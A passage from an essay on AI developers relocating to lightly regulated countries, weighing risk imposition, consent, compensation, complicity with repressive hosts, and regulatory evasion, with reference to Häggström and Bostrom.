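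All these calculations let one person's gain offset another's danger. *Risk Ethics* identifies this as a problem for utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, because utilitarianism makes no moral distinction between risking your own life for some advantage and risking a stranger's. Häggström illustrates the distinction with a taxi driver who could save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, though the jump has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers, but AI companies, Häggström complains, have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

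An unqualified right not to be put at risk would forbid nearly everything, including driving to work. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) notes that many philosophers accept such a right, but that trying to define it raises notorious puzzles. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, looks for principles that protect the people at risk without ignoring the rights of those who create the risk. Häggström agrees that giving every person a veto would halt technological progress, and asks instead for democratic consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom and Amodei, he says it is reasonable to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

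Some people would instead set a limit on the risk they accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction for the sake of AI's benefits, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 of them. The same problem would arise if each developer judged only the risk that its own move added.

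Another common answer is to compensate the victims. Endörfer argues that when an activity is dangerous but very useful, requiring compensation for the harm it does is often a better compromise than banning it. This could work for smaller AI accidents, and founders could deposit money or buy insurance at home before they leave. But victims would need a court able to establish what had happened, and compensation would be impossible after human extinction.

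The developer's best reply is that people are at risk whether or not the project moves. In the first example, they face a 19% chance of catastrophe if it stays and 18.4% if it goes. Nobody asked them about either risk, and if the 18.4% figure is right, most of them would presumably choose it. This argument defeats the claim that moving is always worse for people who have not agreed to it.

One weakness, however, is that people at risk would be agreeing to an estimate they cannot check, made by a company that profits if they accept it. At home, they check such claims through courts, newspapers and elections, and a move takes away some of that ability even if the estimate turns out to be correct. People in the home state lose the most, since foreigners already had little formal say. But foreigners also lose something, because they benefit when a reporter or prosecutor in the home state exposes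 a danger.

### Sharing in a repressive government's gains

A developer that moves may make a repressive government richer, more respected and better able to watch its people. Some of this harm belongs in the comparison. If *catastrophe* includes a government using AGI to make its rule permanent, *r* must include the chance of that outcome. Suppose the chance of an accident after the move is 12% and the chance that the host misuses a working system in this way is another 4%. Then *r* is 16%, and the move that looked beneficial raises the total risk to 19.2%.

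Other harms are too small to change that total but still matter to the people who suffer them. The police might use the project's models to find a dissident's friends, or officials might point to the famous company in their capital when other governments criticise their prisons. Someone can reasonably refuse to contribute to such harms even when refusing would not prevent them, as Glover's chemist might refuse the weapons job.

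How much blame a developer bears depends on what it contributes. Buying electricity from a state utility gives the government money that any large customer could provide, but building a system that the government orders, and letting officials choose its uses, gives them something they may not be able to get elsewhere. The founders' offer is closer to the second case because the state would be their only funder.

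Defenders can reply that the host country's people also have a claim to the technology. A patient in Riyadh did not choose the Saudi government, and it seems unfair to deny her a better diagnosis because of that government. Bostrom gives this some support in his 2026 paper, where he argues that the sick, the old and the poor have the least to lose and the most to gain from AGI arriving soon, and that people in poor countries can generally expect to die sooner than people in rich ones. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore want AGI sooner than his basic models suggest.

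The reply is a better argument against boycotting the country than for moving there, because a developer can sell medical software in Riyadh from San Francisco, much as Amodei proposed for the Gulf. Bostrom's argument about poverty also applies to countries that can't afford to bid for an AI project, whereas the hosts with the most money to offer are among the richest in the world.

A defender of the move could add that democracies also misuse technology, a worry behind Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But a developer that can't publicly refuse its host government's demands or challenge them in court would find it much harder to stop contributing to misuse once it discovered it.

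### Leaving a rule one wants others to obey

Many developers that might move still want their rivals to face inspectors. In the first example, the move helps only because the rivals stay where they are. Suppose every project accepts a similar offer and becomes a fifth more dangerous. The founders' *r* rises from 10% to 12% and *q* from 20% to 24%. Because every project has more money, their chances of being first don't change, and the total risk rises from 19% to 22.8%. A developer that moves in order to reduce the total risk is therefore relying on its rivals not to do the same.

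Häggström compares the thought that someone else will do it anyway, when combined with commercial pressure, to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom says one way an attempt to pause AI could go wrong is that the work continues among less scrupulous developers or in less cooperative states. A developer that moves to a place with weaker oversight contributes to that outcome.

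The objection holds only if the home rules are worth obeying, and they may be illegitimate or harmful. Lawmakers may have written a rule to protect an established company from competitors. Bostrom warns of badly designed regulation that produces "safety theater", where staff fill in forms instead of reducing dangers. He also describes a pause that exempts national security, which could push AI work into military programmes with less democratic oversight. A government might even order a developer to remove safeguards. Leaving to escape such an order would not be cheating, and people have long had good reasons to emigrate from countries with bad laws.

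A developer can check whether the rule it is leaving is useful by asking whether it would object to its most reckless rival leaving for the same reason. It should have no objection if the rule only wastes time, so if the idea alarms it, the rule is probably doing some good. The founders with eight months of funding are not trying to escape any particular rule, so they are less open to the charge of evasion, but they would still benefit from the care that oversight requires of everyone else.

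Even a bad rule seldom justifies moving to a place where every kind of oversight is weak. A developer that objects to pointless paperwork could look for a country that has less of it but still has independent courts and a free press. A developer that must move to get the funding could keep following the home rules it supports and pay an auditor in its home country to report publicly on whether it does. If it finds even that too expensive, this is evidence that part of the offer's value comes from the missing oversight.
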